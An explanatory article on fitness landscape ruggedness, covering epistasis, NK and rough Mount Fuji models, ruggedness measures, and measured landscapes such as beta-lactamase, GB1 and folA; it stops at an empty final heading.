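# Fitness landscape ruggedness and when stepwise selection keeps producing gains

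## What a fitness landscape is and how a stepwise search can stall

A fitness landscape consists of a set of candidates, a rule for which candidates are neighbours, and a score for each candidate. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where the candidates are genotypes (possible versions of an organism's DNA), two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other, and the score is fitness, roughly an organism's success at surviving and reproducing. Computer scientists use the same three parts to study search algorithms, with strings of bits or whole programs as the candidates and a test result as the score. In both fields, the landscape helps predict whether a process that improves something by small steps will keep finding gains, and how good its result will be when it stops.

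The rule for which genotypes count as neighbours matters as much as the scores. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, use the simplest rule, that neighbours differ at exactly one position. A 64-bit string then has 64 neighbours, out of about 1.8 × 10^19 possible strings. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, give a more general rule that assigns every pair of genotypes a probability that copying one produces the other, so some neighbours may be very unlikely to appear.

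A candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours is a local peak, and the highest-scoring candidate is the global peak. A landscape is more rugged the more it departs from a single smooth hill, for example by having many local peaks. Which candidates are local peaks depends on the moves allowed. If a move can change one or two bits instead of only one, each 64-bit string has 2,080 neighbours instead of 64, and some former peaks will have a higher-scoring neighbour.

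### Wright's picture

The geneticist Sewall Wright presented the landscape in 1932, at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics. His mentor E. M. East, who had organised the congress, worried that biologists would not follow the mathematics without pictures (Pigliucci 2008, *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes*). One of Wright's diagrams shows the 32 combinations of five genes with two versions each. Every combination is one step from five others and two steps from ten. Even this small case needs five dimensions, plus a sixth for fitness, and Wright put the number for a real species at about 9,000. So he also drew a flat contour map with hilltops and hollows, which is the picture most people now have in mind.

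Wright expected the map to be very hilly, because a gene that helps in one combination often harms in another. Skipper and Dietrich (2012), in *Sewall Wright’s Adaptive Landscape*, give the estimates as about 10^1000 possible combinations and 10^800 peaks. Wright wrote that on such a map "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", while innumerable higher peaks lie across the valleys. He proposed that a species reaches higher peaks by splitting into small, partly isolated groups. Chance moves some groups downhill, selection then takes them up new slopes, and the successful ones spread. According to Pigliucci, biologists still disagreed more than seventy years later about how likely this is.

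Ronald Fisher, another founder of mathematical genetics, had objected to the picture in a 1931 letter. He argued that peaks become fewer as dimensions increase, leaving one summit with ridges running along it. A peak has to be higher than its surroundings in every direction, and more directions make that harder. But more dimensions also mean more candidates. If every score is an independent random number, a candidate with n neighbours is a peak with probability 1/(n + 1), since it has to be the best of n + 1. Five two-way positions then give about 5 peaks among 32 candidates, and twenty give about 50,000 among a million, so the number of peaks rises even though their share falls. This does not refute Fisher, who was thinking of gene frequencies in a population and not of single genotypes, and real scores are far from random. But it does mean that the number of dimensions alone does not determine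 how many peaks a landscape has.

Pigliucci points out that a flat contour map cannot place every genotype next to all its one-mutation neighbours, so its contour lines have no exact meaning. A valley that looks like a complete barrier on the map may have a way round it in one of the thousands of directions the map leaves out.

### Hill climbing and the alternatives

Hill climbing is the simplest stepwise search. It starts from one candidate, tries a change, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. The random form tries one randomly chosen neighbour at a time, while the steepest form scores every neighbour and moves to the best. Biologists call the corresponding series of uphill moves an adaptive walk, which ends at a local peak.

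According to Nichol and colleagues, a population can behave like a single climber when selection is strong and mutations are rare, so that each new mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. With more frequent mutations, several variants compete at once. Genetic algorithms imitate this competition on a computer by keeping many candidates, copying the better ones more often, mutating the copies, and joining pieces of different candidates.

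Independent sampling, the opposite approach, draws many candidates separately, scores them all and keeps the best. It cannot get stuck on a local peak, and all the draws can run in parallel, but no draw builds on an earlier success.

Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, compared several of these methods on a task designed to favour the genetic algorithm. Each candidate was a 64-bit string divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earned 8 points if all its bits were ones and nothing otherwise. Random hill climbing still found the all-ones string faster, after 6,179 evaluations on average, compared with 61,334 for the genetic algorithm. Steepest ascent did not find it within 256,000 evaluations.

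Steepest ascent failed because, from most strings, no single flip completes a block, so no neighbour is better and the search stops. The random version in this experiment also accepted ties, so it could move across strings of equal score (a neutral network, if they are connected) until one more flip completed a block. The genetic algorithm had a problem that Mitchell and colleagues call hitchhiking, in which a string with a newly completed block multiplied so fast that the wrong bits elsewhere in it spread too.

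Independent sampling would have done far worse than any of them, since only one string in 2^64 is all ones. Hill climbing is faster because it keeps each block once it is complete. One block takes about 300 evaluations, and the waiting times for the eight blocks add up, whereas the odds against getting all eight in one draw multiply. Hill climbing would lose this advantage if only the complete string earned points, because partial progress would not raise the score.

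A drawback of stepwise search is that a one-bit change tests only one block, while a fresh random string tests all eight. Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised algorithm that draws fresh strings and saves every finished block it finds. By their formula, it needs only about 700 evaluations. It is impractical because someone must specify in advance which blocks to save.

### How two changes interact

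Whether a stepwise search stalls depends largely on epistasis, meaning that the effect of one change depends on which other changes are present. Two changes, A and B, are enough to show the main kinds of epistasis. A search that makes one change at a time can reach the candidate with both changes by making either A or B first.

With no epistasis the effects simply add:

| Neither | A only | B only | Both |
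|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Suppose the starting candidate scores 1.0, and change A adds 0.1 and change B adds 0.2 whether or not the other is present. The candidate with both then scores 1.3, and the score rises at each step in either order. If the candidate with both scored 1.25 instead, A would add only 0.05 after B. Biologists call this magnitude epistasis. It changes the size of a gain, but both routes still go uphill. It also depends on the units, since effects that add on one scale may not add after taking logarithms of the scores, but that conversion does not change whether a step helps or harms.

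In sign epistasis a change helps in one context and harms in another:

| Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Change A lowers fitness by 0.1 on its own but raises it by 0.1 once B is present. A stepwise search can't start with A, but it can still reach the combination of both by making change B first.

In reciprocal sign epistasis both routes close:

| Neither | A only | B only | Both |
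|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Each change lowers fitness on its own, but the two together raise it. If these four candidates are the whole landscape, the starting point is a local peak, so a hill climber stays there at a fitness of 1.0, even though a candidate with a fitness of 1.3 is two steps away.

Two mutations can also each help alone but harm together. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations* (Kvitek and Sherlock, 2011) describes a case in yeast grown for 448 generations on scarce glucose. Mutations that disabled the gene *MTH1* arose independently in three lineages, and extra copies of two glucose-transporter genes, *HXT6* and *HXT7*, also arose several times. Both changes are beneficial and increase the production of glucose transporters, yet no clone examined carried the two together. When the researchers built the double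 mutant, it was less fit than either single mutant and less fit than the ancestor. Each mutation had therefore taken its lineage up a different peak. Another pair of genes in the same experiment, *RIM15* and *GPB2*, showed ordinary sign epistasis, which leaves an uphill route open.

A search may still get past a closed pair if a third change opens a detour. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) describes this possibility. For example, a change C added to the last table might score 1.05 alone, 1.1 with A, and 1.2 with both A and B. A climber could then add C, then A, then B, and finally drop C, and the score would rise at every step, from 1.0 to 1.05, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The detour takes four moves instead of the direct route's two, and the final candidate does not contain C, the change that made it reachable.

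A landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis, at least where no neighbours have equal fitness. Srivastava and colleagues report a proof that n peaks require at least n − 1 instances of it. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026) proves that without any instances, every candidate has a direct uphill route to a peak. But *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) reports that landscapes with similar shares of reciprocal sign epistasis can have very different numbers of peaks, depending on how the interactions are spread over the positions. Finding one instance is therefore a reason to look further, but only weak evidence of a trap.

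### Four ways in which gains end

Gains can end in four different ways, and the sections that follow test for these in turn.

If no neighbour is better than the current point, the search is on a local peak, like the starting point in the last table, and more attempts with the same moves won't help. Scoring every neighbour would test this directly. That is easy for a string with 64 neighbours but impossible for a program whose neighbours are all the edits a language model might propose.

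A search can stall even when a better neighbour exists, because it may rarely try that neighbour. In the task with eight blocks, once seven are complete, seven flips in eight land inside finished blocks and achieve nothing. So by the formula of Mitchell and colleagues, the last block takes about 2,400 evaluations, more than a third of the whole run, compared with 300 for the first. The best score stays flat for a long time, as it would on a local peak, but here it helps to run the search longer or use a better way of proposing changes.

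Fisher's geometric model shows how each gain can be smaller than the last even when a landscape has only one peak. It treats an organism as a point in a space of traits, fitness as closeness to a single best point, and a mutation as a random shift. Nichol and colleagues report that in this model, each shift that selection keeps is smaller than the one before by a constant proportion, on average. If gains in score shrank the same way, with each one 80% of the one before, a first gain of 0.1 could never lead to a total of more than 0.5. Whether the total has a ceiling depends on how fast the gains shrink. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any limit, though very slowly. In Fisher's model, gains also become rarer as they become smaller, because a shift of a given size is less likely to help the closer the organism is to the best point.

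The score may also keep rising when the thing it stands for does not. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance often use a proxy score, a measurable number in place of the fitness they care about. Some use the lowest dose that stops a strain from growing, and others use the strain's growth rate at doses that doctors prescribe. Nichol and colleagues note a debate over which measure to use for predicting evolution. A strain could improve on the first measure but not on the second. This is the hardest of the four to notice, because changes keep passing the test and the score keeps rising. Detecting it takes a second measurement that selection has not been acting on.

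## How to measure the ruggedness of a landscape

A hill climber does well on a landscape with one peak and may do badly on one with thousands, so it helps to know roughly how rugged a landscape is before starting a search. Realistic spaces have too many candidates to score them all, so analysts rely on summary measures. They test these measures on artificial landscapes whose ruggedness they can set in advance. The best-known family of such landscapes is the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and Edward Weinberger published in 1989.

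### The NK model

A candidate in the NK model is a string of N sites, each in state 0 or 1. Building a landscape takes three steps:

1. Give each site K other sites as partners.
2. Give each site a table of random numbers, with one entry for every combination of its own state and its partners' states. That makes 2^(K+1) entries per site.
3. Score a candidate by looking up the current entry for each site and adding the N numbers.

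The tables stay fixed from then on. Here is a set for three sites with one partner each (N = 3, K = 1):

| Own state, partner's state | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 (partner: site 2) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Site 2 (partner: site 3) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Site 3 (partner: site 1) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The candidate 000 scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3. Flipping site 1 changes that site's own number from 0.5 to 0.3. It also changes the number for site 3, whose partner is site 1, from 0.4 to 0.3. Site 2 keeps its 0.4, so the candidate 100 scores 1.0. The same procedure gives all eight scores:

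| 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

There are two peaks, 000 and 111. A climber that starts at 000 stays there, and one that starts at 010 can end on either peak.

With K = 0, each site has one better state regardless of the rest of the string, so the landscape has a single peak. A climber can reach it by improving the sites in any order. With K = N − 1, each site's contribution to the score depends on the whole string, so a single flip replaces every contribution. Biologists call this landscape the House of Cards for that reason. It is the landscape of independent random scores from the previous section, and it has 2^N/(N + 1) peaks on average, or about 50,000 for N = 20.

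A landscape can be more rugged than the House of Cards. The maximum for N binary sites is 2^(N−1) peaks, according to Szendro, Schenk and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes*. Half of all candidates are then peaks, arranged like the squares of one colour on a chessboard. The number of peaks also depends on how many letters each site can take. *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* (2013) gives the average for random scores and k letters as k^N/(N(k − 1) + 1). Ten sites with the four letters of DNA give as many candidates as twenty binary sites, but each candidate has 30 neighbours instead of 20, so the average falls from about 50,000 peaks to about 34,000.

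For intermediate values of K, the number of peaks depends partly on which sites are partners. The number is easiest to calculate when the sites are divided into separate blocks and each site's partners are all in its own block. Twenty sites with K = 4 then form four blocks of five. Each block is a small House of Cards landscape with 32/6 ≈ 5.3 peaks on average, so the whole landscape has about 5.3^4, or roughly 800. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017) showed in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* that the number of peaks grows with N at a different rate when partners are random than when they are adjacent, even for large K. Kauffman's early simulations had suggested that the choice of partners hardly matters.

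### The rough Mount Fuji model

The other standard model starts from a smooth hill and adds noise. In the version of Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2014), in *Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes*, one candidate serves as the reference. Every other candidate loses a fixed amount c for each site at which it differs from the reference, and then gains or loses an independent random amount:

score = −c × (number of differences from the reference) + noise

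Ruggedness depends on the size of c relative to the standard deviation of the noise. When c is zero, only noise remains and the landscape is a House of Cards. When c is very large, the landscape is practically a single hill.

For Gumbel-distributed noise, Neidhart and colleagues derived that a landscape with N sites and slope c has roughly 2^N/(N cosh c + 1) peaks, where cosh c is the average of e^c and e^−c. With N = 20 and c = 2, which is about one and a half times the standard deviation of this noise, the formula gives about 14,000 peaks. Even this fairly strong slope removes fewer than three quarters of the peaks of a purely random landscape. But the result depends heavily on the type of noise. If the noise has an upper limit, the share of candidates that are peaks falls much faster as sites are added.

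The slope also affects where the peaks are. In the same example, the reference has a 27% chance of being a peak, but a candidate ten flips away has only a 1.3% chance. A random sample of candidates would mostly come from around that middle distance, so it would underestimate how common peaks are near the top, where a search ends up.

### What an analyst can compute

Counting peaks is the most direct measure of ruggedness, but also the most demanding, because it requires scoring every candidate. Confirming that one candidate is a peak only requires comparing its score with those of its N neighbours.

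Sign epistasis is much easier to sample. One picks a candidate and two sites, then scores the square of four candidates that these sites can form while the rest of the string stays fixed. The worked example has six squares. Two show reciprocal sign epistasis, two show sign epistasis in one direction only, and in the other two each change always helps. In a large landscape, 1,000 random squares take at most 4,000 evaluations and are enough to estimate a share of 10% to within about two percentage points.

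The correlation between neighbours' scores can be measured from pairs of neighbouring candidates alone. In the NK model it equals 1 − (K + 1)/N, or 0.75 for N = 20 and K = 4, because a flip replaces, on average, K + 1 of the N numbers that make up the score. According to Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007), in *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?*, a candidate's neighbours keep, on average, that same fraction of its lead over the average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, a correlation of 0.75 means that a candidate at 0.70 has neighbours that average 0.65. Most changes to a good candidate therefore make it worse, even on a fairly smooth landscape, and a climber depends on the spread of the neighbours' scores around their average to find improvements.

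*Sequence-free landscape inference for directed evolution* estimates ruggedness from the rate at which average fitness decays as random mutations accumulate, without requiring knowledge of which sites changed. The estimates changed only modestly when some mutations were more likely than others. A landscape that is smooth in one region and rough in another may need measurements from many starting points.

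The NK formula gives an average over many draws of the tables, so a single small landscape can differ greatly from it. The worked example has a neighbour correlation of 0.04, but the formula gives 0.33.

A fourth measure, the roughness-to-slope ratio, measures how badly an additive model fits. Szendro and colleagues fit one fixed effect per site by least squares, take the average size of these effects as the slope, and divide the typical error of the fit by the slope. In the worked example, the three effects are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.10, so the slope is 0.37. The typical error is 0.31, which gives a ratio of 0.86.

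The last measure splits the variance of the scores by how many sites are involved. If we write each state as −1 or +1 instead of 0 or 1, any landscape is a sum of an overall average, one term per site, one per pair of sites, one per triple and so on. The multipliers of these terms are the Walsh coefficients. In the worked example, the coefficient for sites 1 and 2 is half the difference between the average score when their states match (1.6) and when they differ (1.1), which is 0.25. The squares of all the coefficients except the overall average add up to the variance. Here single sites account for 57% of it and pairs for 43%. The triple contributes nothing, because with K = 1 no number in the tables depends on three sites. Hwang and colleagues warn that this split can't show whether there is any sign epistasis, since a large pair term may change only the size of a mutation's effect and not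 its sign.

The table compares the worked example with two benchmarks that Szendro and colleagues give for landscapes of four sites:

| Measure | Scores needed | Additive, 4 sites | Random, 4 sites | Worked example, 3 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of peaks | All candidates | 1 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Share of squares with reciprocal sign epistasis | A sample of squares | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share with one-way sign epistasis | A sample of squares | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
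| Roughness-to-slope ratio | Enough to fit one effect per site | 0 | 2.42 | 0.86 |
| Share of variance from interactions | All candidates, for an exact split | 0 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

Interactions account for only 73% of the variance in the random landscape, even though its scores have no structure, because four of its fifteen coefficients belong to single sites and account for 4/15 of the variance by chance. A percentage like this means little without the value for a random landscape of the same size. Szendro and colleagues addressed this by analyzing every four-site subset of larger data sets and averaging the results.

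The last two measures in the table also depend on the scale of the scores. For one set of antibiotic-resistance data, the additive model fitted much better after Szendro and colleagues took logarithms of the doses. Taking logarithms does not change peak counts or sign epistasis.

On ten laboratory data sets, Szendro and colleagues found that most of the measures ranked the landscapes similarly, and that peak counts and roughness-to-slope ratios ranked them identically. The review *How far can you go?* also concludes that most sensible measures agree. But *Predictability of evolutionary trajectories in fitness landscapes* (2011), which studied protein-folding models, found that the measures captured distinct aspects of a landscape. In the NK model, for example, the number of peaks cannot be worked out from the neighbour correlation alone, because for a given N and K the choice of which sites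 are partners affects the number of peaks but not the correlation.

### Why several peaks need reciprocal sign epistasis

In 2011, Poelwijk and colleagues proved the rule from the previous section that, without ties between neighbours, several peaks require reciprocal sign epistasis. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) sketch the argument in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*. Of all the chains of single moves between two peaks, including those with downhill moves, choose one whose lowest candidate is as high as possible, and call that candidate the pass. The candidates just before and after the pass both score higher than it does. They differ at two sites, so exactly one other candidate lies between them. If that candidate scored higher than the pass, sending the chain through it instead would raise the chain's lowest point,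 which contradicts the choice of chain. Both candidates in between therefore score lower than the two they connect, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

In the worked example, the best chain from 000 to 111 runs through 010 and 110. The pass is 010, which scores 1.1. The alternative, 100, scores 1.0.

The converse fails because flipping a third site may lead to a fitter candidate outside a closed square. In the example, the candidates 000, 100, 001 and 101 form the other reciprocal square, and 101 is one of its two high corners. But 101 is not a peak, because flipping site 2 gives 111, which is fitter.

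Saona and colleagues also proved the stronger rule that n peaks require at least n − 1 instances of reciprocal sign epistasis. They link every candidate to its best neighbour, which sorts the landscape into one cluster per peak, and then link the two high corners of every reciprocal square. They show that the second set of links joins all the clusters, and joining n clusters takes at least n − 1 links.

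This minimum is usually far below the actual number. A random landscape on 20 sites has about 50,000 peaks but nearly 17 million reciprocal squares, a third of all its squares. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Riehl and colleagues, which implies that with very many sites a landscape can have a single peak even though almost every square is reciprocal. However, a landscape with reciprocal sign epistasis and no other sign epistasis always has at least two peaks.

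The theorem is weaker when some changes leave the score unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues also describe 2026 work by Ivankov and Zorin, who showed that such a landscape can have several peaks without sign epistasis between any two single changes. The conflict then appears only between combinations of changes, so a sample of squares would miss it.

### False peaks, missed peaks and ridges

Measurement noise makes a landscape look more rugged than it is, because a candidate that scores too high by chance can appear to beat all its neighbours. An additive landscape with equal effects at every site, measured once with independent errors, has the same form as the rough Mount Fuji model, so its formula can be used to estimate the effect of noise. With 20 sites, changes worth about one and a half times the standard deviation of the error, and errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, the formula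 gives about 14,000 apparent peaks where there is only one. Averaging four measurements per candidate halves the error, and would leave about 2,000 apparent peaks if the averaged errors still followed a Gumbel distribution.

The share of reciprocal squares can be less sensitive to noise. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, added noise to an NK landscape with N = 15 and K = 7. Noise of up to a fifth of the scores' standard deviation raised the share only from 18.9% to 19.8%. They did not test the number of peaks. Their landscape was also already rugged. By the NK formula, the scores of neighbours typically differ by about one standard deviation, five times the largest noise. The same noise would reverse more comparisons on a smoother landscape, where neighbours differ less.

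A simple way to avoid false peaks caused by measurement error is to count a candidate as a peak only if it is fitter than every neighbour by some margin. *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation*, a study of RNA molecules, accounted for the measurement error between replicates in its definition of a peak.

With incomplete data, an analyst misses real peaks and counts false ones. Suppose an analyst scores a random tenth of the genotypes in a House of Cards landscape with 20 sites. The sample contains only about 5,000 of the 50,000 real peaks, but about 44,000 genotypes look like peaks because most of their neighbours are missing from the sample. The count is nearly right even though almost nine in ten of the apparent peaks are false. The analyst can identify the false peaks by scoring the missing neighbours of each apparent peak.

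Shares change less than counts when part of a landscape is missing. When Huang and colleagues deleted half of their landscape, the share of reciprocal squares fell only from 18.9% to 17.7%, but access to the highest peak by uphill routes fell from 0.67 to 0.32 because the deletions broke the routes. *Ecological landscapes guide the assembly of optimal microbial communities* reports good estimates of ruggedness from as little as 0.1% of the possible combinations of species.

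Filling the gaps with a fitted model can bias the measurement. *Inferring fitness landscapes by regression produces biased estimates of epistasis* (2014) found that fitted landscapes typically look less rugged than the true ones. For instance, the additive fit to the worked example misses the peak at 000. It predicts a score of 0.8 there, the lowest of the eight predictions, but the true score is 1.3.

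Even perfect measurements cover only the moves that the analyst allowed. If site 3 in the worked example had to stay at 0, both 000 and 110 would be peaks. If site 3 can change, 110 is no longer a peak, because 111 is fitter and one step away. In a House of Cards landscape, a candidate has a 1/6 chance of being a peak on 5 sites and a 1/21 chance on 20 sites, so a peak on 5 sites has only a 2/7 chance of remaining one when 15 more sites are added. Laboratory studies that vary only a handful of sites have the same limitation.

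A low peak count doesn't guarantee an uphill route to the top, either. Srivastava and colleagues report that in the NK model with a small, fixed K, the chance of an uphill route across the whole landscape goes to zero as sites are added, because some groups of partners block each other regardless of the rest of the string. In the rough Mount Fuji model, they report, any upward slope is enough to make a route to the reference very likely on a large landscape. Yet in the 20-site examples above, the NK landscape has about 800 peaks and the rough Mount Fuji landscape has about 14,000.

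## What fully measured genetic landscapes look like

An analyst chooses how rugged to make an NK landscape, so model landscapes can't show how rugged real ones are. To find out, biologists choose a few mutations in a gene, build every combination of them and measure the fitness of each. They call the result a combinatorially complete landscape.

Five mutations, for example, give 2^5 = 32 variants. A population can acquire the five in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. An order is an open route, or accessible path, if fitness rises at every step. Each single mutant lies on 24 of these routes and each double mutant on 12. If one of the single mutants is missing from the data, nobody can tell whether its 24 routes are open or whether the variants next to it are peaks.

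Most large data sets are missing many genotypes because researchers usually mutate a natural gene at random, which produces most of the single mutants but few of the more distant combinations. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between complete landscapes, partly sampled ones, and those that a model has reconstructed from incomplete data. Only a complete landscape gives exact counts of peaks and open routes.

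### Five mutations in a resistance gene

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations in the gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics. Together, the five mutations raise resistance about 100,000-fold. They can occur in 120 different orders, but 102 of these include at least one step that fails to raise resistance, because four of the five mutations don't help in some combinations. Resistance rises at every step in the other 18 orders, though many of those are very unlikely to occur. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that much of protein evolution is similarly constrained and that its course may be largely repeatable. In the Harvard Gazette (2006), Weinreich added that the frequency of harmful mutations doesn't by itself explain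 why so many orders fail, since these five are known to improve resistance together.

Eighteen open routes are few compared with the 120 in a smooth landscape, but many compared with the average in a random one, which Franke, Klözer and colleagues (2011) calculated in *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways*. A direct five-step route to the global peak passes through five variants before the peak, counting the start. If scores are random, those five are equally likely to come in any of 120 orders, and only one order rises all the way. Each of the 120 routes therefore has a 1 in 120 chance of being open, so the average is one open route. If the start also has the lowest score of all, the same reasoning gives an average of five.

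Franke and colleagues also analysed eight mutations in the fungus *Aspergillus niger*, each harmful alone. Of the 256 combinations, 186 had measured fitness values, and a statistical analysis supported treating the other 70 as unable to live. Subsets of four mutations differ widely. One has a single peak, with 9 of the 24 direct routes to it open. Another has three peaks and no open direct route to the highest, while a subset with four peaks has two open routes. Researchers who studied only one subset could therefore reach very different conclusions about how constrained evolution is, depending on which four mutations they chose.

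### Detours in protein GB1

With two versions of each site, a population can only make a change or undo it, but real proteins can have any of 20 amino acids at each site. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, built all 20^4 = 160,000 combinations at four sites of GB1, a small antibody-binding part of a bacterial protein. They defined fitness by how well a variant folds and binds, and estimated it by sequencing the mixture before and after a binding test in a test tube. Only 2.4% of the mutants were fitter than the natural protein, and the best was nearly nine times as fit, according to *How far can you go?*. The experiment missed some variants, so 6.6% of the fitness values come from a regression model, according to *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens*. Such models tend to make a landscape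 look smoother.

Wu and colleagues first considered only two amino acids at each of four sites, the natural one and the one found in a fitter quadruple mutant. They found 29 such sets of 16 variants in which the quadruple mutant was the only peak. In these sets, between 1 and 12 of the 24 direct routes to the peak were open to stepwise selection. These are the easier cases, because they left out sets with a second peak.

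Wu and colleagues then looked for ways around closed pairs, meaning pairs of changes with reciprocal sign epistasis. Suppose a protein would be fitter with site 1 changed from A to B and site 2 from C to D, but either change alone lowers fitness. Site 1 may be able to change from A to another amino acid, E, then site 2 from C to D, and finally site 1 from E to B. If each step raises fitness, selection can produce both changes. They call this a conversion bypass, and found at least one for more than 40% of about 20,000 closed pairs. Fewer than 20% had a detour through a temporary change at another site, like the change labelled C in the first section.

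Any particular bypass is unlikely to work. On average, 1.2 of the 36 possible conversions for each closed pair were open, as were 0.27 of the 38 possible detours through another site. But the number of possible detours grows with the length of the protein. If all 56 amino acids of GB1 were free to change, a closed pair would have 1,026 possible detours, and about seven would be open at the same success rate. That estimate is probably too high, because a detour works only if the extra site interacts with the pair, and Wu and colleagues had picked their four sites for strong interactions. These sites contain 12 of the 20 strongest positive interactions between pairs of sites in the whole protein.

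The experiment also treats every amino acid as one step from every other. In a living cell, a single DNA mutation can change a codon, the three letters that encode an amino acid, in only nine ways, so it can reach at most 9 of the 19 other amino acids. Srivastava and colleagues warn that ignoring the genetic code can make the global peak look more reachable than it is. The extra replacements also open routes to other peaks. In simulations they describe, on rough Mount Fuji landscapes, adding possible letters at each position increased the number of open routes to the global peak but made them a smaller share of all open routes, which lowered the chance of ending there.

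### Hundreds of peaks in the folA gene

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured the fitness of 99.7% of the 4^9 = 262,144 possible variants of nine neighbouring DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene *folA*. These letters encode three amino acids in dihydrofolate reductase, the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim targets. The researchers edited the variants into the chromosomes of living bacteria, grew six parallel mixed cultures for 14 hours at a trimethoprim dose that halves growth, and sequenced them before and after.

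The enzyme did not work in 93% of the variants. Papkou and colleagues kept a nonworking variant only if a single mutation could make it work, which left a connected landscape of 135,178 variants. It has 514 peaks, and 408 of them are less fit than the natural gene. The researchers classed 74 peaks (14%) as high, with resistance at least a hundred times that of the natural gene.

They then simulated a million adaptive walks from random starting variants, and 76.5% ended on one of these 74 peaks. The high peaks have very large basins. A peak's basin is the set of variants with at least one open route to it, and basins can overlap. In the worked example of the previous section, seven of the eight candidates can climb to 111 and five can climb to 000, so four belong to both basins. In *folA*, the median basin covers 69% of the landscape for a high peak and contains 28 variants for a low peak.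 Nearly half of all variants can reach all 74 high peaks.

Much of this comes from position 27, where all the high peaks have one of two similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate. Their codons differ only in the last letter, so one mutation can switch between them. Of the walks to high peaks, 78% began by acquiring one of the two, and smaller improvements followed at the other positions. The choice of starting points also helped, because most walks began with a forced step from a broken enzyme to a working one. Broken enzymes make up 87% of the landscape, and each has only about one neighbour in it, a working variant. The analysis left out almost half of the measured variants, most of them broken enzymes with no working neighbour.

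The *folA* data also confirm that most long direct routes are closed. Among variants with some open route to a high peak, 86% of the shortest routes are open when the peak is two steps away, 39% at four steps, 21% at five and 1% at nine. The five-step figure is close to the 15% that Weinreich and colleagues found for beta-lactamase. But the number of routes grows so fast with distance that many are still open. An average variant has about 1,200 shortest open routes to high peaks and only two to low ones.

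Closed steps force only short detours, with the shortest open route to a high peak averaging 6.65 steps, compared with 6.06 if every step were open. A thousand walks from the same starting variant typically reached about 30 different high peaks, so the data don't support the idea that evolution would repeat itself at the level of DNA.

### Binding sites for three regulators

Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (July 2026) reported much less favourable landscapes in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*. CRP, Fis and IHF are proteins that control many *E. coli* genes by attaching to short stretches of DNA nearby. For each protein, the researchers varied the eight most informative letters of its binding site, giving 4^8 = 65,536 variants. They placed each variant next to a gene for a green fluorescent protein, so that stronger binding made the cell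 dimmer, then sorted the cells by brightness and sequenced them.

These landscapes are incomplete, with 49% of the variants remaining for CRP, 66% for Fis and 63% for IHF after quality checks. Each landscape has more than 2,000 apparent peaks, about as many as when Westmann and colleagues randomly shuffled the measured strengths among the same variants. Because the shuffled landscapes have the same gaps, missing variants alone don't explain the resemblance. Measurement error might explain part of it. When the researchers measured 130 variants of each site more directly, the strengths from the two methods correlated at only 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.97 in the corresponding check of 250 *folA* variants.

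On average, open routes to a peak were 1.5 steps longer than the shortest distance for CRP and 1.8 steps longer for Fis and IHF. These averages cover all open routes, including roundabout ones that a population may rarely take, so they aren't comparable with the figure of 0.6 extra steps for *folA*, which covers only the shortest open route. Simulated walks that reached a high peak took just over three steps, about 0.4 more than the minimum.

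Westmann and colleagues counted a peak as high if it was stronger than the natural binding site. Only 10% of walks ended on such a peak for CRP, 15% for Fis and 13% for IHF, though that is still almost three times the share in the shuffled landscapes. An earlier data set for TetR, another bacterial regulator, shows a similar pattern. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* reports 2,092 peaks among 17,765 variants, with only 58 stronger than the natural site.

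### Whether ruggedness traps a population

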